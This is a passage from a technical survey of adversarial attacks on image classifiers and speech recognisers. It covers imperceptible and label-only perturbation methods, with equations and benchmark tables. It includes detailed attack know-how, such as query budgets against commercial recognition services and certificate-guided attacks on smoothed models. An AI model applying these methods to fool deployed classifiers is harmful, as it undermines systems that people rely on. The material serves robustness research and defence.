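How much longer a perturbation must be when it is confined to textured areas depends on how sensitive the classifier is to the pixels there. In the four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the first and fourth pixels have the most influence, and the shortest adversarial perturbation has an L2 length of 0.10. If only those two pixels lie in texture, an attack confined to them needs a length of 0.103, which is almost no increase. If only the second and third pixels do, the attack needs a length of 0.42, about four times the shortest length.

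### Choosing pixels one at a time

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) decides where to make changes using a surrogate, a second model whose gradients the attacker can compute. It sums the absolute gradient over the three colour channels at each pixel and ranks the pixels by the total. It uses a surrogate trained to resist attacks because the gradients of such models tend to concentrate on edges and textures.

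The attack then goes down the list, trying all eight ways of raising or lowering red, green and blue by the full budget at each pixel and sending each version to the target model. It keeps the best version if it brings the image closer to misclassification, and otherwise leaves the pixel as it was. It stops as soon as the label changes. Each pixel takes eight queries, so a full pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400,000 for a 224 by 224 photograph.

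The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels.

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, full access | 100% | 0.0343 |
| GreedyPixel, full access | 100% | 0.0006 |
| GreedyPixel, scores only, up to 20,000 queries | 60.0% | 0.0002 |
| The same with pixels in random order | 54.9% | 0.0004 |
| GreedyPixel, scores only, up to 100,000 queries | 98.1% | 0.0005 |

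GreedyPixel's LPIPS distance is less than a fiftieth of AutoAttack's, probably because GreedyPixel changes few pixels and stops at its first success, while about 70% of AutoAttack's changes are as large as the budget allows. The choice of pixels explains little of the difference, since the distance is only 0.0004 even when the order is random. Ranking the pixels mainly reduces the number of queries. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit on how much each pixel could change, the changes became easier to see, and people judged only 20 of 50 ImageNet examples to be indistinguishable from the originals.

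### Smooth perturbations

Another way to hide a perturbation is to give it the same structure as the picture. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, make neighbouring pixels change together where the image is flat, while allowing abrupt differences across edges. They give every pair of nearby pixels a weight wᵢⱼ, which is large if their colours are similar and small if an edge separates them. From a raw perturbation z they compute the smoothed perturbation r that minimises

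(α/2) · Σ wᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² + (1 − α) · ‖r − z‖²

The full formula also rescales each rᵢ by the total weight of its pixel's connections. The first term penalises differences in r between similar neighbours, and the second keeps r close to z. If z brightens one sky pixel by 0.04 and darkens the next by 0.02, strong smoothing moves both changes towards 0.01. If the two pixels lie on opposite sides of an edge, their changes stay almost as they were.

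Zhang and colleagues built this into the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises z while the classifier receives the image with r added. On Inception v3, the mean L2 distance fell from 4.91 to 3.00, while the success rate stayed at 99%. They call this surprising because they had expected an extra constraint to make the perturbation larger.

The likely reason is that the ordinary attack was a weak baseline. The smoothing step is invertible, so the attack can still reach every perturbation, and the shortest possible distance is the same with or without smoothing. The ordinary attack must therefore have stopped well short of its optimum. In the tests by Zhao, Liu and Larson, a full Carlini–Wagner search on the same type of network averaged a distance of 0.92. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, an L2 version of PGD averaged 1.80 without smoothing, and smoothing raised the distance to 2.10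 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 96%. The argument for smoothing is therefore that the changes are harder to see. Zhang and colleagues show that their examples still look clean after a filter exaggerates local contrast, while the same filter makes the noise from other attacks visible.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, smooth the perturbation without regard to the picture. They use DeepFool to find a nearby point x_p on the decision boundary and the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there. They blur w to get a smooth direction w̃, then go far enough along it to reach the estimated boundary:

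r = [ w·(x_p − x) / w·w̃ ] · w̃

If the label hasn't changed, they repeat the procedure from the new point.

In the four-pixel classifier, darkening every pixel equally takes an L2 length of 0.12, slightly above the minimum of 0.10. If the weights were 5, −1, 1 and −3 instead of 5, 1, 1 and 3, the minimum would still be 0.10, but darkening the second and fourth pixels would raise the score. An even change would then have to darken every pixel by 0.3, for a length of 0.6. The gradients of real networks change sign from pixel to pixel, so smooth perturbations usually have to be larger than unconstrained ones.

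On the ImageNet classifier VGG16, SmoothFool's slight blur reduced the share of the perturbation's power in fine detail from 87% to 5%, but raised the mean L2 distance from DeepFool's 0.25 to 0.58. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose from roughly 0.2 to 1.6. SmoothFool succeeded on more than 99.9% of images in all these tests. Dabouei and colleagues argue that a larger change is acceptable because a smooth one can pass for a shadow. A blur about as wide as the whole picture left a nearly uniform tint, which still fooled their CIFAR-10 classifiers on half of the images.

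### Warping and recolouring

A change that looks like a shadow or a tint may not need to be small, so some attacks aim for a natural-looking image and allow large differences in pixel values.

Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 with stAdv, short for "spatially transformed adversarial examples". It adds no noise. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the original. If that point lies a quarter of the way to the right-hand neighbour, the new value is three quarters of the pixel's own value plus a quarter of the neighbour's. The attack optimises the displacements to minimise

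misclassification loss + τ · (differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels)

The second term makes nearby pixels move together, so lines bend gently instead of breaking up. Warping also benefits from masking automatically, because moving pixels within a perfectly flat area, where they all have the same colour, changes nothing.

As the rotated photographs of Sharif and colleagues showed, L2 distance is a poor guide to how visible a warp is. It compares each pixel only with the one at the same position, so it doesn't account for a pattern having merely moved. For example, a row of pixels across a fence might have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the fence moves one pixel to the right, four of the eight values switch between black and white, and the L2 distance is 2. Brightening every black pixel to 0.71 and darkening every white one to 0.29, without moving the fence, also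 gives an L2 distance of 2, but it swaps the brightness of the posts and gaps and removes most of the contrast.

Recolouring causes a similar problem. A slightly warmer tint across a whole photograph changes almost every value, so the L2 distance is large even though edges and textures stay the same. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shift attack randomly changes the hue and saturation of the whole image until the label changes. Dabouei and colleagues gave it 100 attempts per image, and it fooled VGG16 on 91% of ImageNet photographs. They object that it often produces odd results such as blue apples, and argue that these no longer count as adversarial examples because colour helps identify the object. The later Natural Color Fool attack tries to avoid such results by taking its colours from real photographs.

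### Images from generative models

Generative models offer a more general way to make an altered image look natural. Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Diff-PGD combines PGD with these denoising steps, which remove some of the noise that the attack adds. DiffAttack and ACA (a "content-based" attack) optimise the internal representation from which Stable Diffusion generates an image. They can change the shape, texture or details of an object.

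*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compared these attacks with its own on 1,000 photographs. The table gives the results for Swin, a transformer-based image classifier. MUSIQ is a neural network's estimate of image quality, with higher scores being better. Unlike LPIPS, it is computed from the altered image alone.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget of 8 levels | 98.5% | 7.85 | 0.038 | 51.9 |
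| Natural Color Fool | 63.7% | 69.92 | 0.271 | 49.8 |
| ACA | 79.6% | 50.70 | 0.334 | 55.7 |
| DiffAttack | 89.7% | 30.45 | 0.114 | 55.7 |
| Diff-PGD | 69.1% | 11.26 | 0.028 | 55.3 |
| AdvAD | 100% | 1.19 | 0.0004 | 56.2 |

Natural Color Fool changes colour values by a root mean square of about 46 levels. Diff-PGD has a larger L2 distance than PGD but a smaller LPIPS distance, which suggests that denoising makes the change less noticeable. In Li and colleagues' sample images, the recolouring attack and the attacks based on Stable Diffusion worked reasonably well on a photograph of one clear object, but produced unnatural colours and textures in a more complex scene. The attacks based on Stable Diffusion are also slow. On ResNet-50, ACA took almost 23 hours for the whole set and DiffAttack almost ten, compared with 37 minutes for AdvAD and 25 seconds for PGD.

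### AdvAD: a diffusion process without a diffusion model

AdvAD borrows the mathematics of diffusion but uses no generative model. It first mixes the original image x with random noise n₀:

x_T = √α_T · x + √(1 − α_T) · n₀

Here T is the number of steps, usually 1,000, and α rises from almost 0 to 1 as the step number t counts down from T to 0. An ordinary diffusion model would need a trained network to estimate the noise. AdvAD added the noise itself and so knows it exactly. If it removed n₀ step by step, it would recover the original. Instead, it alters the noise slightly at each step:

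1. It estimates the final image by removing all the remaining noise at once.
2. It gives this estimate to the classifier under attack, which returns a probability p for the correct label.
3. It sets the noise to n = n₀ − √(1 − αₜ) · ∇log(1 − p), which pushes the image towards misclassification.
4. It clips n so that no entry is too far from n₀.
5. It takes one denoising step with n.

Li and colleagues show that the result is

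x′ = x + Σ λₜ δₜ

where δₜ = n₀ − n is the alteration at step t, and λₜ is the fall in the ratio √(1 − α)/√α during that step. This explains how the clipping in step 4 keeps the change within a budget ε. Suppose there are only two steps, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0. The weights λ are 2 and 1. The clipping limit is the budget divided by the starting ratio, or ε/3, so no value can change by more than 2 · ε/3 + 1 · ε/3 = ε.

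The random noise does not appear in this formula, and substituting each step into the next shows that it also cancels out of the estimates given to the classifier. Despite the terminology, AdvAD is therefore equivalent to a gradient attack that starts at the original and takes many small steps. The perturbation stays small because the weights λ shrink during the run, and so does the gradient of log(1 − p) as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. PGD's steps, by contrast, stay the same size even after the attack has succeeded.

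The effect of the number of steps supports this reading. The table shows attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 levels and the share of examples that also fooled another network, MobileNet-v2.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 | LPIPS | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6% | 8.17 | 0.0517 | 41.4% |
| AdvAD, 10 steps | 100% | 7.21 | 0.0547 | 44.3% |
| AdvAD, 100 steps | 100% | 1.97 | 0.0026 | 23.5% |
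| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 99.7% | 1.06 | 0.0005 | 18.3% |

With ten steps, AdvAD does about as well as PGD. Nearly all of its advantage in image quality comes from taking more, smaller steps, which also make its attacks transfer less well to other models. PGD-Imp's small steps gave a similar distance on a ResNet-50 (0.89) without diffusion mathematics, although the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

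AdvAD spreads its changes fairly evenly over the picture instead of hiding them in texture. Even so, its LPIPS distance on ResNet-50 was 0.0005, against 0.0021 for SSAH, an attack that confines its changes to fine detail. Its L2 distance was also smaller, at 1.06 against 2.65. Hiding changes in texture matters most when the perturbation has to be large, as it does for transfer or against a robust model.

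A variant called AdvAD-X stops altering the noise whenever the estimated image already fools the classifier, and weakens the changes in regions that matter less to the classifier's decision. It reached an L2 distance of 0.34 on ResNet-50 with a 100% success rate. This result applies only if the attacker can feed unrounded pixel values into the network, because rounding would erase many of the changes.

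### Natural and unchanged are different goals

Clements and Lao distinguish two kinds of similarity. An altered image has "fidelity" if it looks like a natural picture, and preserves "composition" if it keeps the defining elements of the original. Adding faint noise all over a photograph preserves its composition but loses fidelity. Cleanly recolouring a red car blue does the reverse.

In the Swin results, PGD scores much better than ACA on LPIPS, which compares the image with the original (0.038 against 0.334). It scores worse on MUSIQ, which doesn't use the original (51.9 against 55.7). Both rankings are valid because they suit different viewers. A moderator who sees only the uploaded picture will notice PGD's noise but can't know that the car ACA recoloured used to be red, while someone who has the original will see the new colour at once and may miss the noise.

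A natural-looking attack also has to leave the correct label unchanged. Small perturbations rarely change it, but a generative model can redraw an object until it looks like something else, and then the classifier's new label is no longer a mistake. No image quality score can rule this out, so people have to agree that the original label still applies before the attack can be called a success.

The two goals also call for different ways of reducing a change. Averaging a noisy image with its original halves the noise, but averaging the shifted fence with the original produces a blurred fence with grey edges instead of halving the shift. An attacker has to shorten the displacements to make a warp smaller, and may have to adjust the hue instead of blending the pixels to weaken a recolouring without odd intermediate colours.

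## Attacks that start from a large change and reduce it

An attacker who sees only labels learns little from small changes to the original image, because almost all of them leave the label unchanged. Queries near the decision boundary are more informative because they show which side of it an image is on. Most label-only attacks therefore start from any image the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and use nearly all their queries to bring it closer.

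### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first such attack that worked on large photograph classifiers. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model labels differently from the original. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, it starts from a real picture of that class instead. It then repeats four steps:

1. It draws random noise and scales it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
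2. It adds the noise and adjusts the image so that its distance from the original stays the same, which makes this a sideways step.
3. If the model still gives a wrong label, it moves the image slightly towards the original and checks the label again.
4. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the input misclassified. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way, and has converged when that step is close to zero.

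On ResNet-50, the attack's median L2 distance was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and about a third smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, although both of those attacks use gradients. It needed 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 44 passes in total for DeepFool.

Much of the effort in these attacks goes into reducing noise that is already hard to see. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people clearly saw a cat and no trace of the dog, but the model still output "Dalmatian".

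The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it. Against defensive distillation, FGSM failed completely, while the Boundary Attack's distances from the original images grew by only 8% on handwritten digits and by about half on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked on two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. These models were harder to fool, and most of the perturbations had a root-mean-square size of 8 to 25 brightness levels out of 255.

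### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards failed steps, although they also give information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successful and failed steps to estimate the boundary's direction. Each round of the attack has three parts.

The attack first runs a binary search along the straight line between the misclassified image and the original, and stops close to the decision boundary, where the image is still misclassified.

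It then adds B tiny random vectors u₁, …, u_B, all of the same length, to this image and checks the label each time. Let φ_b be 1 if the image with u_b added is still misclassified and −1 if it isn't, and let φ̄ be the average of these values. The estimated direction is

v = Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b / (B − 1)

Each vector gets a weight of +1 if it keeps the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. In the weighted average, the components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves a direction roughly perpendicular to it. Subtracting the mean weight, φ̄, from each weight reduces the noise when the image lies slightly off the boundary and most of the weights agree. The number of vectors, B, starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

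Finally, the attack steps along v, further into the misclassified region. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance from the original image divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new image is misclassified. The next round's binary search brings the image back to the boundary.

The step away from the boundary is useful because it changes the perturbation's direction. Suppose we attack the four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, starting from an all-black image, which it labels "dog". For simplicity, we assume in the table that every direction estimate is exact.

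| Stage | L2 distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Black image | 0.927 |
| First binary search | 0.139 |
| Step along v | 0.258 |
| Second binary search | 0.108 |
| Step along v | 0.181 |
| Third binary search | 0.103 |
| Shortest possible | 0.100 |

The first binary search removes most of the distance, but the remaining perturbation has a poor direction because it darkens each pixel in proportion to its brightness. Each step along v adds change where the classifier is most sensitive, and the next binary search shrinks the whole perturbation.

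For L∞, the attack uses only the signs of v, and its binary search clips the changes instead of scaling them. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a smooth enough classifier, the L2 version converges to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. This point need not be the closest adversarial example.

The table gives their median L2 distances for ResNet classifiers.

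| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label: Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label: HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label: Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label: HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen label: Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
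| ImageNet, chosen label: HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, a distance of 9.75 is a root-mean-square change of about 6 brightness levels, and a distance of 0.84 is about half a level. HopSkipJump still hadn't converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

The number of queries matters because online services limit queries and may flag a stream of nearly identical images. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours.

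### Later gains in efficiency

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on attacks that search over directions. These attacks look for the direction θ with the smallest f(θ), the distance from the original at which the label changes along θ.

Measuring f takes a full binary search, but comparing θ with a nearby direction takes only one query. The attacker moves a distance f(θ) in the new direction and checks the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is at least as close in that direction. An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, combines many such comparisons to estimate the gradient of f.

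Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum. It keeps a second direction m, which accumulates past updates, and estimates the gradient at a point between the two:

θ̃ = (1 − α) · θ + α · m

It then uses the estimate to update θ and m. The table shows mean L2 distances on ImageNet when any wrong label counts as success. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
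|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA (HopSkipJump in a smaller search space) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

After 10,000 queries, momentum alone reduces Sign-OPT's distance by 27% on Swin but increases it by 6% on Inception-v4. The larger gains come from drawing the random directions from a space of 56 by 56 pixels and from taking likely directions from the gradients of surrogate models. The smaller space has 9,408 values, compared with 268,203 in the full Inception-v4 input. Surrogates help most when queries are scarce, but the attacker must have suitable models of their own.

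*Triangle Attack* (2021) draws a triangle whose corners are the original image, the current adversarial image and a new candidate, and varies the angles until the candidate is misclassified. It neither estimates a gradient nor returns to the boundary in every round. According to *RLGPA* (2026), two L0 attacks work by restoring original values. Pointwise restores them greedily as long as the label stays wrong, while SparseEvo uses an evolutionary search to choose which ones to restore.

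### The choice of starting image

All these attacks search only near their current image, so the result can depend on where they start. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one photograph, and the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar size. In that case, the starting noise had little effect on the final distance.

The starting point matters more when the attacker wants a particular label or has few queries. Chen and colleagues began their targeted attacks from an arbitrary picture of the target class, and suggest that this may trap the attack in a poor local minimum. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) starts by replacing the photograph's finest detail with that of a fractal pattern, then replaces coarser and coarser detail until the label changes. It also adds fractal detail during the attack to help escape local minima. It produced smaller perturbations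 than HopSkipJump on images that are difficult for HopSkipJump.

Finding a starting point is particularly hard for attacks that change every value by the same amount, up or down, to keep the L∞ distance small. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen et al., 2026) takes a picture of the target class and records only whether each of its values is higher or lower than in the original. Moving the original's values in those directions produced the target label at some strength for 10.1% of ImageNet pairs, compared with 0.5% when the picture came from another class. GuidedRay therefore makes many varied patterns of directions from target-class pictures and tests each with a single query before it refines one that works.

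*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that earlier work concentrated on refinement and neglected the choice of the first direction. Its attack chooses that direction from the frequencies present in the original image, which takes no queries. A poor first direction is difficult to correct with fewer than 100 queries.

### Shrinking the budget and searching again

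An attacker who sees the model's scores can find a first adversarial example more easily. In *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019), the attack has an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. It moves each block of pixels to the upper or lower limit of the budget, whichever brings the scores closer to a wrong label. Once the label changes, it refines the result:

1. A binary search finds the smallest budget at which the same pattern of increases and decreases still fools the model. The attack projects the image to this budget by moving every value to its new upper or lower limit.
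2. The attack searches within the smaller budget for another adversarial example.
3. If it finds one, it returns to the first step. Otherwise it stops and keeps the projected image.

For a linear classifier, the first projection gives the smallest possible L∞ distance because the best pattern is the same at every budget. On a real network, a different pattern may work at a smaller budget, so DeepSearch searches again.

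The Parsimonious attack is a useful comparison because it also moves pixels to the limits of the budget but has no refinement stage. The table gives the average L∞ distance as a percentage of the image's largest value. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Network | Success rate, Parsimonious | Success rate, DeepSearch | L∞ distance, Parsimonious | L∞ distance, DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
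| SVHN, undefended | 100% | 100% | 4.59% | 1.89% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% | 100% | 3.36% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 98.3% | 99.3% | 3.16% | 1.50% |
| SVHN, defended | 78.9% | 83.1% | 4.86% | 3.35% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 47.4% | 47.7% | 3.45% | 2.48% |

DeepSearch's distances are less than half as large on the undefended networks and about 30% smaller on the defended ones. On ImageNet, the distance is roughly 4 levels instead of 8. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the projection from that of the repeated search.

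Zhang and colleagues leave the queries used for refinement out of their totals. Their average of 561 queries per ImageNet photograph covers only the search for the first adversarial example.

### Steps that a certificate guarantees

A binary search must test each smaller perturbation to see whether it still works. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a robustness certificate to choose steps that should keep the label wrong. A certificate gives a radius around an image within which the model's label cannot change. Researchers usually use certificates to show that no adversarial example lies close to an ordinary image, but they also apply to images the model gets wrong.

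Most of their tests use randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁))

E₀ is a lower estimate of the share of copies with the most common label, and E₁ is an upper estimate of the share with the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, E₀ = 0.9 and E₁ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

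Certificates guide both stages of the attack. While the label is still correct, no adversarial example can lie within the certified radius, so the attack takes a step long enough to leave that region, subject to a maximum length. Once the label is wrong, it turns back towards the original x₀:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1 − δ) · min(ρ, ε_max) · (x₀ − xᵢ) / ‖x₀ − xᵢ‖

(The published formula has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would move the image away from the original.)

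In the simplest version, ρ is the certified radius at xᵢ. The full version also uses the certificates of earlier misclassified images, which sometimes allow a longer step. The small number δ keeps the step inside the certified region, and ε_max limits its length. With a radius of 0.64 and δ = 0.05, an image at distance 2 from the original can move to distance 1.39 and keep its wrong label. As the image nears the boundary, the vote becomes closer, and the radius and the steps shrink.

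The guarantee is statistical because the model estimates the shares from a limited number of noisy copies. The refinement also moves straight toward the original, so it mainly shortens the perturbation and does little to improve its direction.

The table compares the attack with PGD at σ = 0.5. The distances are medians over successful attacks only.

| | Success rate, certificate-guided | Success rate, PGD | L2 distance, certificate-guided | L2 distance, PGD | Time per image, certificate-guided | Time per image, PGD |
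|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 0.34 s | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.53 s | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 4.49 s | 51.46 s |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the certificate-guided attack's distances are 7% and 10% shorter than PGD's, at nearly the same success rate. The larger gap on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because PGD also succeeded on many photographs where the certificate-guided attack failed, and these may need larger perturbations. Measuring distance relative to each image's certified radius partly corrects for this. The certificate-guided attack still did better on this measure, with a median distance 127% above the radius, compared with 211% for PGD.

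These baselines are weak for a test of minimum distance. Cullen and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a single fixed weight in each run, and the attack's median distance on ImageNet was 33. They didn't test DDN or FMN. The results also combine both stages, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from refinement.

An attack can give only an upper bound on an image's robustness, while the certificate at the original image gives a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the median attack distance was 56% above the certified radius, so the bounds were fairly close for a typical image. Cullen and colleagues recommend that model owners keep certificates and vote shares secret, since an attacker who knows the shares and σ can calculate the radius. Even a rough guess at σ can be enough for the attack to work.

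### A second stage for speech

Speech attacks can exploit auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) first look for a perturbation that makes a speech recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. At this stage, they limit the largest change to the sound wave and lower the limit after each success, without considering what people can hear.

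The second stage starts from that perturbation and minimises

loss(x + δ, y) + α · audibility(x, δ)

where y is the chosen sentence. The audibility term adds up the parts of the perturbation that are louder than the masking threshold, which is the level below which the original recording hides them. The attack raises α while the recogniser still outputs the chosen sentence and lowers α when it doesn't. Unlike the label-only attacks, this stage needs the recogniser's gradients.

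Every example produced the chosen sentence, and listening tests supported the claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Because the first stage finds a perturbation that already fools the recogniser, the second can be used mainly to move the noise to places where the speech covers it.

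## Moving a finished adversarial example back towards the original

Post-hoc shrinking takes the original image and a finished adversarial example from any attack, and returns an image that is closer to the original but still fools the model. The basic methods need the original because it determines which direction to move, but all they need from the model is its label for each image they try.

### Scaling the perturbation

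The simplest method keeps the direction of the perturbation δ and shortens it:

x″ = x + k · δ, with k between 0 and 1

This is the adversarial example at k = 1 and the original at k = 0. Every image in between has valid brightness values, so none needs clipping.

A binary search finds where the label changes. It keeps a lower value of k, at which the model is right, and an upper value, at which the model is wrong. Each step checks the midpoint, which replaces the lower value if the model is right there and the upper value if it is wrong. The version that Tajima and Ono use in EvolBA returns the upper value, so the model is known to misclassify the resulting image. Ten checks locate the change of label to within 0.1% of the perturbation's length.

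On the four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.20. The score along the line is 0.6 − k, and a negative score means "dog".

| Check | k | L2 distance | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 | cat |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.150 | −0.150 | dog |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.125 | −0.025 | dog |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.113 | 0.038 | cat |
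| 5 | 0.594 | 0.119 | 0.006 | cat |
| 6 | 0.609 | 0.122 | −0.009 | dog |

Six queries remove nearly all the overshoot, but scaling leaves the four changes equal, so the length can't fall below 0.12. (Restoring individual pixels can alter these proportions.)

Label-only attacks such as Sign-OPT compare this distance across many directions, while post-hoc scaling measures it only in the direction of the existing perturbation.

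For L∞, it is better to clip the largest changes than to scale all of them. Take the perturbation chosen by hand in the first section, which darkens the first pixel by 0.12 and the fourth by 0.05:

| | First pixel | Fourth pixel | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original perturbation | −0.120 | −0.050 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Scaled to the boundary | −0.096 | −0.040 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| Clipped to the boundary | −0.090 | −0.050 | 0.103 | 0.090 |

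Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of projection in DeepSearch.

Rounding limits what scaling can do. When no value has changed by more than one brightness level, as in the PGD-Imp examples, rounding restores the full perturbation if k is above one half and removes it if k is below one half. With larger perturbations, the attacker should round each image before checking it, or the saved file may no longer fool the model.

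### Using scores to find the boundary faster

An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate where the boundary lies instead of always checking the midpoint. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, do this at the end of their attack, FAB. Let a be the wrong class's lead at the adversarial example, and b the correct class's lead at the original. If the lead changes steadily along the line, the boundary is at

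k = b / (a + b)

In the FGSM example, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, so the first estimate is exactly right. (The published formula has a sign error that would triple the length of this perturbation instead of shortening it.) Networks aren't linear, so FAB makes three estimates, each time replacing one end of the line with the new point, which takes three forward passes.

Three estimates aren't always enough. In the two-pixel example from the discussion of DeepFool, the boundary lies at 87.7% of DeepFool's perturbation. The first estimate is 86.2%, and the next two are closer, but all three fall slightly short of the boundary and don't fool the classifier, so the search ends with the perturbation it started with. The first three checks of a binary search also fall short, but the fourth, at 93.8%, fools the classifier.

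FAB also shortens the perturbation while it runs. Like DeepFool, it steps towards a linear estimate of the boundary, but it pulls each step towards the point on that estimate nearest the original. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it cuts the perturbation by 10% and continues from there. Croce and Hein found that, on a digit classifier trained to resist attack, FAB did worse with these cuts but without the pull towards the original, which suggests that shortening the perturbation doesn't replace correcting its direction.

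The shortest perturbation isn't always the most useful. Cullen and colleagues require a certified radius above zero because an example exactly on the boundary would have a radius of zero, which would probably prompt further inspection in a system that computes certificates.

### When a smaller perturbation works and a larger one doesn't

A binary search for the smallest working k assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes several times, the search still returns a misclassified image, but perhaps not the closest one. Suppose the model is wrong for k between 0.15 and 0.30, and again above 0.80. At the first check, k = 0.5, the model gives the correct label, so the search continues in the upper half and ends near 0.80, with a perturbation more than five times as long as necessary.

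This can happen with networks trained on FGSM examples. Such training takes little computation but sometimes fails suddenly, which researchers call "catastrophic overfitting". The network's accuracy against FGSM rises while its accuracy against PGD falls towards zero. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) checked 100 points along the FGSM direction for each image. After the failure, networks often classified an image correctly at the full perturbation but misclassified it at a smaller one. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fixed length of the training perturbations, because training never includes the points in between. Two networks trained with multi-step attacks did not show this effect.

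*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) measured how accuracy changed with perturbation size for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 8 levels. After catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM perturbation and rose again as the perturbation grew. A network trained with one-step DeepFool examples also lost its robustness, but longer perturbations remained more effective against it, so the assumption behind binary search doesn't always fail after catastrophic overfitting.

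*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) and its successor, *Sign-OPT* (2019), both deal with this problem. *Sign-OPT* notes that binary search works only within a small region, and that in general a finer search must come first. For the local case, the 2018 attack starts from a known distance, changes it by 1% at a time until the label flips, and then runs a binary search between those two distances. This is slow if the boundary is far away, since reducing a perturbation to 60% of its length takes 51 steps. It also finds the change of label nearest to the starting distance, so if it started at k = 1 in the example above, it would miss the region closer to the original.

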